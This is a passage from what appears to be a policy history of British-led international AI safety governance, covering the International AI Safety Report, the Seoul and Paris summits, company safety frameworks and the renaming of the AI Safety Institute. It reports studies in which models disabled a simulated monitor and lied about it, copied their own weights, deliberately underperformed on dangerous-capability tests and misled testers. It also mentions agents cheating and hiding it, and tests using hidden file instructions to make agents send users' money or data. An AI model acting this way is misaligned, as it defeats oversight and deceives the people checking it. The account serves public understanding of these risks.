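The January 2025 report described loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Its summary of the section now included the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" as an outcome that some experts took seriously. In 2024 some experts had considered loss of control a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because of its severity. In 2025 the equivalent group called it a "modest-likelihood" risk. The report also distinguished passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, from active loss of control, in which a system works to undermine its overseers.

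The January edition listed ten abilities that might, in some combination, let an AI system escape control, including deception, persuasion and copying itself. Evidence about these abilities was becoming more direct. OpenAI had tested its o1 model for all ten or paid others to do so, and one outside group concluded that o1 was capable of simple scheming, meaning it could pursue a goal by evading oversight. The report still concluded that no existing system could undermine human control.

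The October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report added a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave answers that misled the testers. Most of this evidence came from laboratory settings, and the update described its implications for ordinary use as uncertain.

The February 2026 edition has the strictest definition of loss of control, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, and the most evidence. In one study, a model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. In the same study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. But these were artificial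 settings, and models still failed at practical steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report now gives deployment as much prominence as ability and inclination, because a capable system with harmful tendencies can do little damage if nobody gives it access to anything important.

Over 21 months, the argument moved from theory towards experiment, while the verdict on existing systems stayed the same. Governments at Bletchley had accepted only the phrase "unintended issues of control" and had left out extinction. Bengio could include extinction because no government had to approve his wording.

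### Which governments stood behind it

The United States had a member on the panel for the first two reports, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the 2026 edition. The panel's other member countries, including China, remained. According to Bengio's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations nominated a representative. The report's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate if one counts the UN, the EU and the OECD, but it makes the American absence easy to miss.

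It is not clear when the United States left the panel. The November 2025 update still credited 30 countries, but the secretariat may have been counting every nation it had invited. In July 2025, the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* described the panel as nominees from 30 nations, even though it listed Australia as "awaiting nomination".

The loss of American support mattered more politically than scientifically. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the government with the most direct power over those companies no longer endorsed the shared account of the risks that Britain had wanted the Report to provide. Britain's rules, unlike the IPCC's, did not let American officials contest individual sentences, so they had less reason to stay and gave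 up little by leaving.

Support from the other governments did not commit them to much either. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, and some governments have circulated them. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the January edition and names Australia's panel member. In Britain, DSIT sent the same edition to Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary select committee. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 edition and quoted Stephen Clare, one of that edition's two lead writers, on the need to understand a "potentially quite wild situation". A law or a regulator's rule that relied on the Report would be much better evidence of its influence than any of these.

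Ministers from South Korea and India used some of the British campaign's vocabulary in their forewords, though their concern was not unprompted, since Britain had asked their governments to take part. In 2024 the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, wrote that autonomous systems might exceed human control. In 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, drew attention to "dangerous capability thresholds" and to developers' promises to act if a model crosses one. He also tied safety to India's priorities of inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. The British foreword of 2026, by the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, is about trust, adoption, security and growth, and does not contain the word "risk".

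### Objections and replies

Bengio has conceded that the report is too slow more readily than he has conceded any other criticism. He wrote that he introduced the updates because AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Even so, the 2026 edition, published in February, was soon out of date. It reported that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and that evidence of systems undermining oversight came from the laboratory. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described agents from leading companies that had recently escaped containment to cheat at their assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Ministers who still relied on the February edition that autumn would have been too reassured.

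The procedure also concentrates influence. Bengio chooses the writers, and he had signed both of the famous public warnings of 2023, the call for a pause and the statement on extinction. The 2026 edition describes a possible route to safety through research on AI that can make predictions but does not act on its own. LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded, takes this approach. Contributors have also included people who disagree with him, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who are known for doubting forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The choice of writers is harder to defend on geography, because almost all their institutions were in Europe or North America. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, was the clear exception. Nominees from Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia could comment on the 2026 drafts.

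Seoighe's complaint about tone points to a further problem, that the gravest risks have the least evidence. Bengio answers with the evidence dilemma, in which a government that waits for proof may act too late. This is a good reason to discuss loss of control at length, and the writers are candid about what they do not know. In 2024 they wrote that expert opinion "cannot replace research". But they repeatedly report that "some experts" find a catastrophe plausible and others do not, without estimating how many hold each view. For the 2026 report, they worked with forecasters on likely advances in AI's capabilities. Similar estimates, even rough ones, would have improved the section on loss of control.

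Another objection is that the Report treats safety as a matter for engineers. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that the January 2025 edition concentrated on technical fixes, and that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. A model can work exactly as designed and still cause harm because of how an organisation uses it. The criticism was fair to that edition, whose chapter on solutions was called "Technical approaches to risk management". The 2026 version of the chapter is called "Risk management" and has new sections on institutions and on helping society withstand failures. Roel Dobbe, who wrote the paper, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, though Bengio's team did not say whether his paper had prompted the changes.

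### The UN's own panel

Britain meant to run the Report only temporarily. In January 2025 the UK government said it would provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a "suitable long-term international home", and mentioned talks at the UN and among the AI safety institutes. The UN's scientific panel on AI, the obvious candidate, has since become a separate project. A UN advisory board recommended the panel in 2024, and it released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

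The UN panel has a wider scope than the British-hosted Report. Its seven areas include human rights, democracy, the environment, child safety and the economy. It also has a much larger official audience. Days after the release, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for their first formal dialogue on governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Most of these states had no seat on Bengio's original panel.

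Some of the British effort's main ideas have nevertheless reached the UN. The panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, which is very close to the evidence dilemma. Bengio said at the release that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Because he leads both projects, the similarity is partly one scientist taking his argument to a larger forum, which makes it weaker evidence that the UN independently reached the same view.

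Bengio presents the British-hosted Report and the UN panel as complementary, with the Report going deeper on frontier risks. But they overlap, because the UN panel also covers security and the reliability of AI systems. There is a case for keeping both, since a small team that needs no government's approval can publish faster and more bluntly. But if most governments come to cite the UN panel instead, Britain will be funding a specialist supplement to the panel's work. Staff at the British institute and Mila were still running the Report's secretariat when the 2026 edition appeared.

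## Seoul and the spread of the British model, 2024 to 2025

On 21 and 22 May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit, in Seoul. At the summit, governments agreed two more non-binding texts, and 16 AI companies promised in writing to set limits on the risks they would accept. Over the following year other states set up bodies resembling Britain's AI Safety Institute, and ten members, including the EU, formed a network of such bodies.

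### What governments agreed

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The same ten countries had backed the statement on testing at Bletchley, so Britain's core group of partners had not grown. The leaders treated safety as one of three "interrelated" goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In an annex, they stated their intention to cooperate on AI safety science and their "shared ambition" to build an international network for it.

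The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not join this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined for the first time. China had also stayed out of the leaders' declaration, although Ritchie and colleagues note that it did not rule out taking part in future. The 27 countries made up 14 per cent of the UN's members, slightly less than six months earlier.

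The word "catastrophic", which Sunak had worked to get into the Bletchley Declaration, appears in none of the Seoul texts. The ministers wrote instead of "severe risks", which they described much more clearly. One such risk was a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups to develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model with the ability or tendency "to evade human oversight", for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the other signatories had now endorsed a fairly full description of how people might lose control of an AI system, a danger the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned only vaguely.

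The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals before the next summit, in France, but none of them promised to adopt the resulting thresholds. In its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government called the plan a first step towards global standards.

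### What the companies promised

The companies made more specific promises than the governments. Nine of the original 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

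Under the commitments, archived in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them and monitors how close its models come to them. It also sets out how it will keep the risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.

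If a model reaches a threshold, the company follows a process it has written down in advance. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would be below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do all this by the French summit in February 2025. The company could leave out details that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but it was still supposed to share those details with trusted bodies such as its home government.

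The procedure began in industry, where Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The British government included the idea in its list of suggested practices before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their own policies by the time of the Seoul summit, and Ritchie and colleagues write that the Commitments drew on all three. Britain and South Korea therefore helped to spread a practice that some of the companies had already adopted.

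The Commitments are voluntary, with no inspector or penalty. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. Britain had little special standing under the text because it defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. None of the 20 signatories had its headquarters in Britain, although Google's AI laboratory did.

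A reporter asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Weeks earlier, Politico had reported that three leading developers were not giving the Institute early access to their models.

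### Who published a plan

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, includes ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that joined later, Magic and Nvidia. Of the other eight, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

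Reviewers disagree about whether IBM and Samsung broke the promise, so their counts differ. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 companies, including those two and all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only the other six. The higher figure seems fairer because the Commitments required a framework "focused on severe risks", and METR does not think IBM's document meets that description.

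The deadline probably had some effect. Bengio and colleagues found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, which is consistent with companies rushing to finish before or soon after the French summit. Progress then stopped, and in December METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same 12 companies.

### How good the plans were

Working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

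These marks are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since other dangerous industries have had decades to develop their methods. They assessed only the frameworks, so a company with careful practices but a short document would score poorly. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, though the review discloses this.

More importantly, every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds were the central promise of Seoul, and under the Commitments it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Many of the companies' thresholds, however, depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. For loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Several also measured their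 risks against those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules.

xAI's framework shows how easily a company could withdraw a threshold. Its draft contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained the limits. The company had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them.

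Cohere published a framework but declined to cover the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves. It argued that studies of these dangers had immature methods and often lacked a clear theory of how harm would occur. That is a defensible reading of the evidence, but the omission shows that a company could keep the promise to publish while rejecting one of the main concerns behind it.

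A broader assessment of companies' conduct found that publishing a framework did not guarantee good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, Mistral AI and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that never signed the Commitments. xAI had published a framework, but Mistral had not by the end of 2025.

The frameworks have since gained some legal force outside Britain. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as one. In the EU, companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice must give their frameworks to the regulator. These rules address the main weakness of the Seoul text, but they leave companies considerable freedom over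 what they write.

### Institutes in other countries

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) credits Britain with the idea of a state institute for AI safety. It identifies the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with the same design. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The table combines this survey with *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and with later lists of institutes. The budgets are those announced by late 2024.

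| Body | Start | Announced funding | Main work | Relation to Britain's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024–25 | Testing, standards | Same design |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Unclear | Test design, standards | Same design |
| EU AI Office | First half of 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | Enforcing the AI Act, testing | Separate origin |
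| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | 2022; safety institute from May 2024 | S$50 million to set up | Research, testing | Existing body with a new role |
| Canada's institute | Funding announced April 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Testing | Apparently similar |
| France's AI Evaluation Centre | July 2024 | Unclear | Research, testing | Distinct, with more emphasis on innovation |
| South Korea's institute | By November 2024 | $7.2 million over four years for research on AI-generated content | Research, testing | Later institute |
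| India's institute | By 2025 | Unclear | Research, testing | Later institute |

According to one British official, the US government had planned its institute months before the Bletchley summit, so even that institute was not simply a copy of Britain's. Araujo and colleagues nevertheless judge that the preparations for Bletchley strongly influenced both the American and Japanese institutes.

The EU AI Office owes the least to the British model and has the most power. EU officials had been designing an institution to govern AI since 2021, and the Office can enforce the AI Act, whereas the British institute depends on companies' consent. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the Office was not really a safety institute, because the European Commission had given it that role as an afterthought. More than 104 days after its launch, the Office still had no chief scientist and no head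 of its safety unit. After 81 days, Britain's taskforce had published its first progress report and had several prominent recruits. Despite hiring more slowly, the Office may have more influence over companies than the British institute because it is a regulator.

Some institutes existed mainly in name. Australia and Kenya became founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* lists seven institutes set up since Britain's, none of them in either country. The network could admit them because its *Mission Statement* (2024) also allowed for "government mandated offices". In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that the Chinese AI Safety Network, sometimes described as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, had little government involvement and no website in Chinese.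 They could not tell whether it had contributed anything to the projects listed on its English site.

### The Network

Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, launched the international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit. China was not included, although a Chinese scientist had proposed a similar network at Bletchley. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and looked likely to join, but in September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would be the last initial member (CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*). The other initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

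The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. They agreed to work together on research, testing methods, the interpretation of results and the inclusion of more countries. Most of the money announced, more than $11 million from governments and foundations, was for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for abuse or fraud. The American government's fact sheet on the launch, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, does not list Britain among the funders.

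The Network's most concrete work has been its joint tests. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which Singapore led. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two openly available models in ten languages. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass them.

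The third exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. In one kind of test, a user gives the agent a harmless task, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the aim was to learn how to test agents rather than to rank models. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

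### Dropping the word "safety"

During 2025 both Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. That July the head of the South Korean institute said that members had discussed renaming the Network too at a meeting in Canada, but had not approved the idea because some opposed it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Rachovitsa writes that Britain and the United States made the proposal. The public summary of Yoo's interview describes the proposal only as following their rebranding, so her attribution is plausible, but the Network has not confirmed it.

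The opponents prevailed only until December 2025, when the members became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego. Britain announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributing it to "evolving priorities" and the need to keep pace with the technology. MLex saw a draft document that similarly described a "re-focus". Neither account explains why the members who had objected in the summer changed their minds.

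Britain has since led the Network as Network Coordinator, replacing the United States, the first chair. The United States remained a member but became less active, and Rachovitsa concluded from the joint tests that it had distanced itself. NIST, the American standards agency, still published the Network's findings as its own news in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice for outside testers. The British institute's account, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), lists the same ten members and says that the guide builds on American guidance.

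### Imitation and belief

Governments may have founded testing institutes because they shared Britain's fear of catastrophe, or for other reasons. The Centre for Future Generations thought that governments were competing to shape international rules, each according to its own vision. An institute also gave a country a place in the Network for a few million pounds a year, without imposing new duties on its companies. Araujo and colleagues described similarities among the institutes but did not try to explain why states had created them.

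Such motives are compatible with Finnemore and Sikkink's account of a norm cascade, in which many governments join without being convinced. It is harder to tell whether these governments accepted that states should guard against catastrophic AI risk, or only that a modern state should be able to test AI.

Some evidence supports the more demanding interpretation. The Centre for Future Generations found that the British, American and Japanese institutes and the EU AI Office had all expressed concern about severe risks, including loss of control. The ministers' statement in Seoul also described those risks in detail. But statements are easy to make, and the Network's joint work has mostly dealt with languages, fraud, privacy and methods of measurement, which would interest even a government that had never worried about catastrophe.

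In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the Network's members agreed that tests should have clear objectives, be repeatable by others and take account of different languages and cultures. They had not agreed whether a test should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm in the real world. In 2023, harm had been the British institute's reason for testing. Members could now cooperate without settling the question of risk models, which probably helped to keep the Americans in the group.

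Copying Britain's institute also had little to do with adopting rules. The United States built one of the closest counterparts to it, then moved away from the language of safety. The EU did not copy the British design but imposed legal duties on developers of the most advanced models. California, which did not belong to the Network, made companies' safety frameworks compulsory. The number of institutes is therefore a poor measure of how far concern about catastrophic risk had spread.

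The dispute over the Network's name is better evidence, because some members resisted the new name for about five months, defending the idea of safety when its most powerful supporters were abandoning the word. Rachovitsa quotes the head of the South Korean institute as saying, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear." If Rachovitsa is right that Britain helped to propose the new name, those members were opposing Britain to defend a British norm.

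## Paris and the renaming, February 2025

Between 13 January and 14 February 2025, the British government adopted a plan to expand the AI economy, declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, and removed "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Ministers explained each decision separately, but many observers saw them as a single change in policy.

### A plan for growth

Keir Starmer became prime minister in July 2024, when Labour defeated Sunak's Conservatives. Within days his government asked Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, to write a plan for AI. The government published his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. Clifford urged ministers to expand the state's AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, to speed up planning approval and power supply for data centres in special zones, and to open public data to researchers and companies.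 He judged that investing too little was a much greater risk for Britain than investing too much.

Clifford also wanted ministers to keep expanding the AI Safety Institute. He called its success "a significant and growing source of international influence for the UK" and asked that any law on frontier models preserve the trust and cooperation it had built. He argued that Britain would also gain some say over the values, safety and governance of future systems if it had "national champions" of its own in AI. At Bletchley, Britain had sought such influence by hosting talks and offering to test foreign companies' models.

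Ministers replied the same day in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). They accepted the recommendation on the Institute, promised to confirm its funding in coming spending reviews and said they intended to give it a basis in law. In his foreword, Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and promised to make Britain "an AI superpower", reviving a phrase from Boris Johnson's 2021 strategy. He mentioned safety once, as something Britain had already built. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, noted a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

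Sunak's government had also put growth first in its white paper of March 2023. Sunak then added a campaign on catastrophic risk, which Starmer inherited. The Paris summit, four weeks after the Action Plan, was the first large international meeting at which Starmer's government had to decide how strongly to pursue that campaign.

### The summit in Paris

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February. It called the event the AI Action Summit and used it largely to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for European AI.

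Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped grade the companies' safety policies before Bletchley, was disappointed by the summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies' safety frameworks had to be presented in hotels around the city, and the new edition of Bengio's report was given a back room. Delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of present-day harms muted as well.

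On the second day, US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also said American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times had reported the day before that the United States wanted the summit's statement to avoid existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but discusses the other two at some length. If The Times was right, the French hosts had refused two of the three American demands, which would help explain why the Americans did not sign. The hosts probably needed little persuading to leave out existential risk, given how they had arranged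 the programme.

### Catastrophe and control in the summit texts

The table compares the Bletchley Declaration with the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
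| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | Nothing |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models able or inclined "to evade human oversight" | Nothing |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons | Nothing |
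| Next step on frontier risks | Shared research and national policies | Proposals for risk thresholds before the French summit | Nothing |

The Paris signatories' statement includes a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In it they praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. Most of the statement concerns access to AI for poorer countries, open models, jobs, energy use and market concentration in a few companies.

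A note attached to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That limit does not explain the gaps in the table, because participants at the earlier summits also left military AI aside but still addressed bioweapons and cyber-attacks by criminals or terrorists.

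Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, about twice as many signatories as Britain had gathered. All the countries except the Vatican are UN members, so about 30 per cent of UN members supported the statement, close to the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. But this was no longer the norm Britain had promoted, because the main summit text left out catastrophic risk just as more governments joined the process.

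Of the 28 countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also signed the Paris statement, including China and India. The other six were Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign, but a country could also be missing from the list because it sent nobody with authority to sign.

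### Britain's reasons for not signing

A government spokesperson told reporters that Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest," a spokesperson said. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, was vaguer that evening, telling reporters there were parts "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

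On its face, Britain's complaint about national security meant that the text had too little on the dangers of AI, while the American complaint seems to have been that it had too much on other subjects. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* therefore concluded that the two countries had stayed out "for very different reasons". The texts support this interpretation, since the Paris statement contained none of the language on weapons or control that British diplomats had obtained at the two earlier summits.

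Some people who had no wish to defend the British government shared its complaint. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who was in Paris and had been among the most worried delegates at Bletchley, told Carroll (2025), in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, that the signatories' only plan for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, "which is completely meaningless". In March, Clark (2025) said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that British negotiators had worked hard for wording that balanced opportunity with security but had failed to get all of it.

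Britain's objection about global governance is less convincing. The Paris text was unclear, since it listed the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20 without settling which of them should do what. But Britain had drafted the Bletchley Declaration around "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which is no clearer.

A gap on national security does not by itself explain Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), produced at a summit Britain co-hosted in May 2024, mentioned neither catastrophe nor national security. It did support cooperation among safety institutes, and ministers addressed severe risks the next day, so Sunak's government had less reason to object. Still, governments often sign texts they find incomplete, and Starmer's could have signed and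 published a statement of what was missing.

Ministers were also slow to say which words they objected to. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. In April the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words ministers had wanted removed. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that the science minister, Patrick Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details". In a July letter answering another peer, Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated the two original reasons almost word for word and quoted no passage from the statement.

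Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on work, but its refusal to sign the statement drew criticism. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said that the government risked its "hard-won credibility as a world leader" on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, doubted that the industry could reconcile its growing need for energy with the statement's environmental aims. He was also glad that Britain had kept the chance to work closely with American partners, but he did not mention national security.

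### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, now the technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and defence officials. His department said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", the department said.

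The press release left out loss of control, which may be why several journalists reported that the Institute was turning to crime and cyber-attacks alone. But Kyle did discuss it in his speech, according to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then said that the Institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Sunak had also used the word "catastrophic", but it did not appear in the statement from the Paris summit, which had ended three days before Kyle's speech.

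The table compares the areas techUK (2024) listed for the Institute's earlier tests with the remit Kyle announced and the research areas the AI Security Institute has since published.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Core work | Core work, with closer ties to defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre |
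| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Within the general remit on misuse | A criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Core work, under "autonomy" | Core work, under "autonomy", "control" and "alignment" |
| Safeguards | Core work | Core work |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the work on societal impacts | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not a published area of testing | Ruled out |
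| Other effects on society | "Societal impacts" | "Human influence" and "societal resilience" |
| Legal powers over companies | None | None |

The Institute had worked on bias, including a demonstration at Bletchley of a model's career advice to richer and poorer teenagers. A team looking for security risks would have little reason to run that test. But freedom of speech had not been one of the Institute's published subjects, so Kyle gave up very little by ruling it out. He may have mentioned it to reassure listeners who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship, a suspicion Vance had voiced in Paris that week.

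Kyle also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He had just mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had surprised governments in January. He praised American companies for taking security seriously and said that Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. He sought to reassure companies worried about regulation that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

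The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic. A new Sovereign AI unit, which ministers had promised in January as a way to build up British capabilities, had arranged it. The company and the government would look for uses of AI in public services and science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies, and said the company would keep working with the Institute. Ministers wanted similar agreements with other leading developers. The same department was now testing Anthropic's models for danger and seeking the company's help with economic growth. This gave the department another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose cooperation the Institute already needed, though it does not show that anyone softened a test.

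### Did Britain abandon AI safety?

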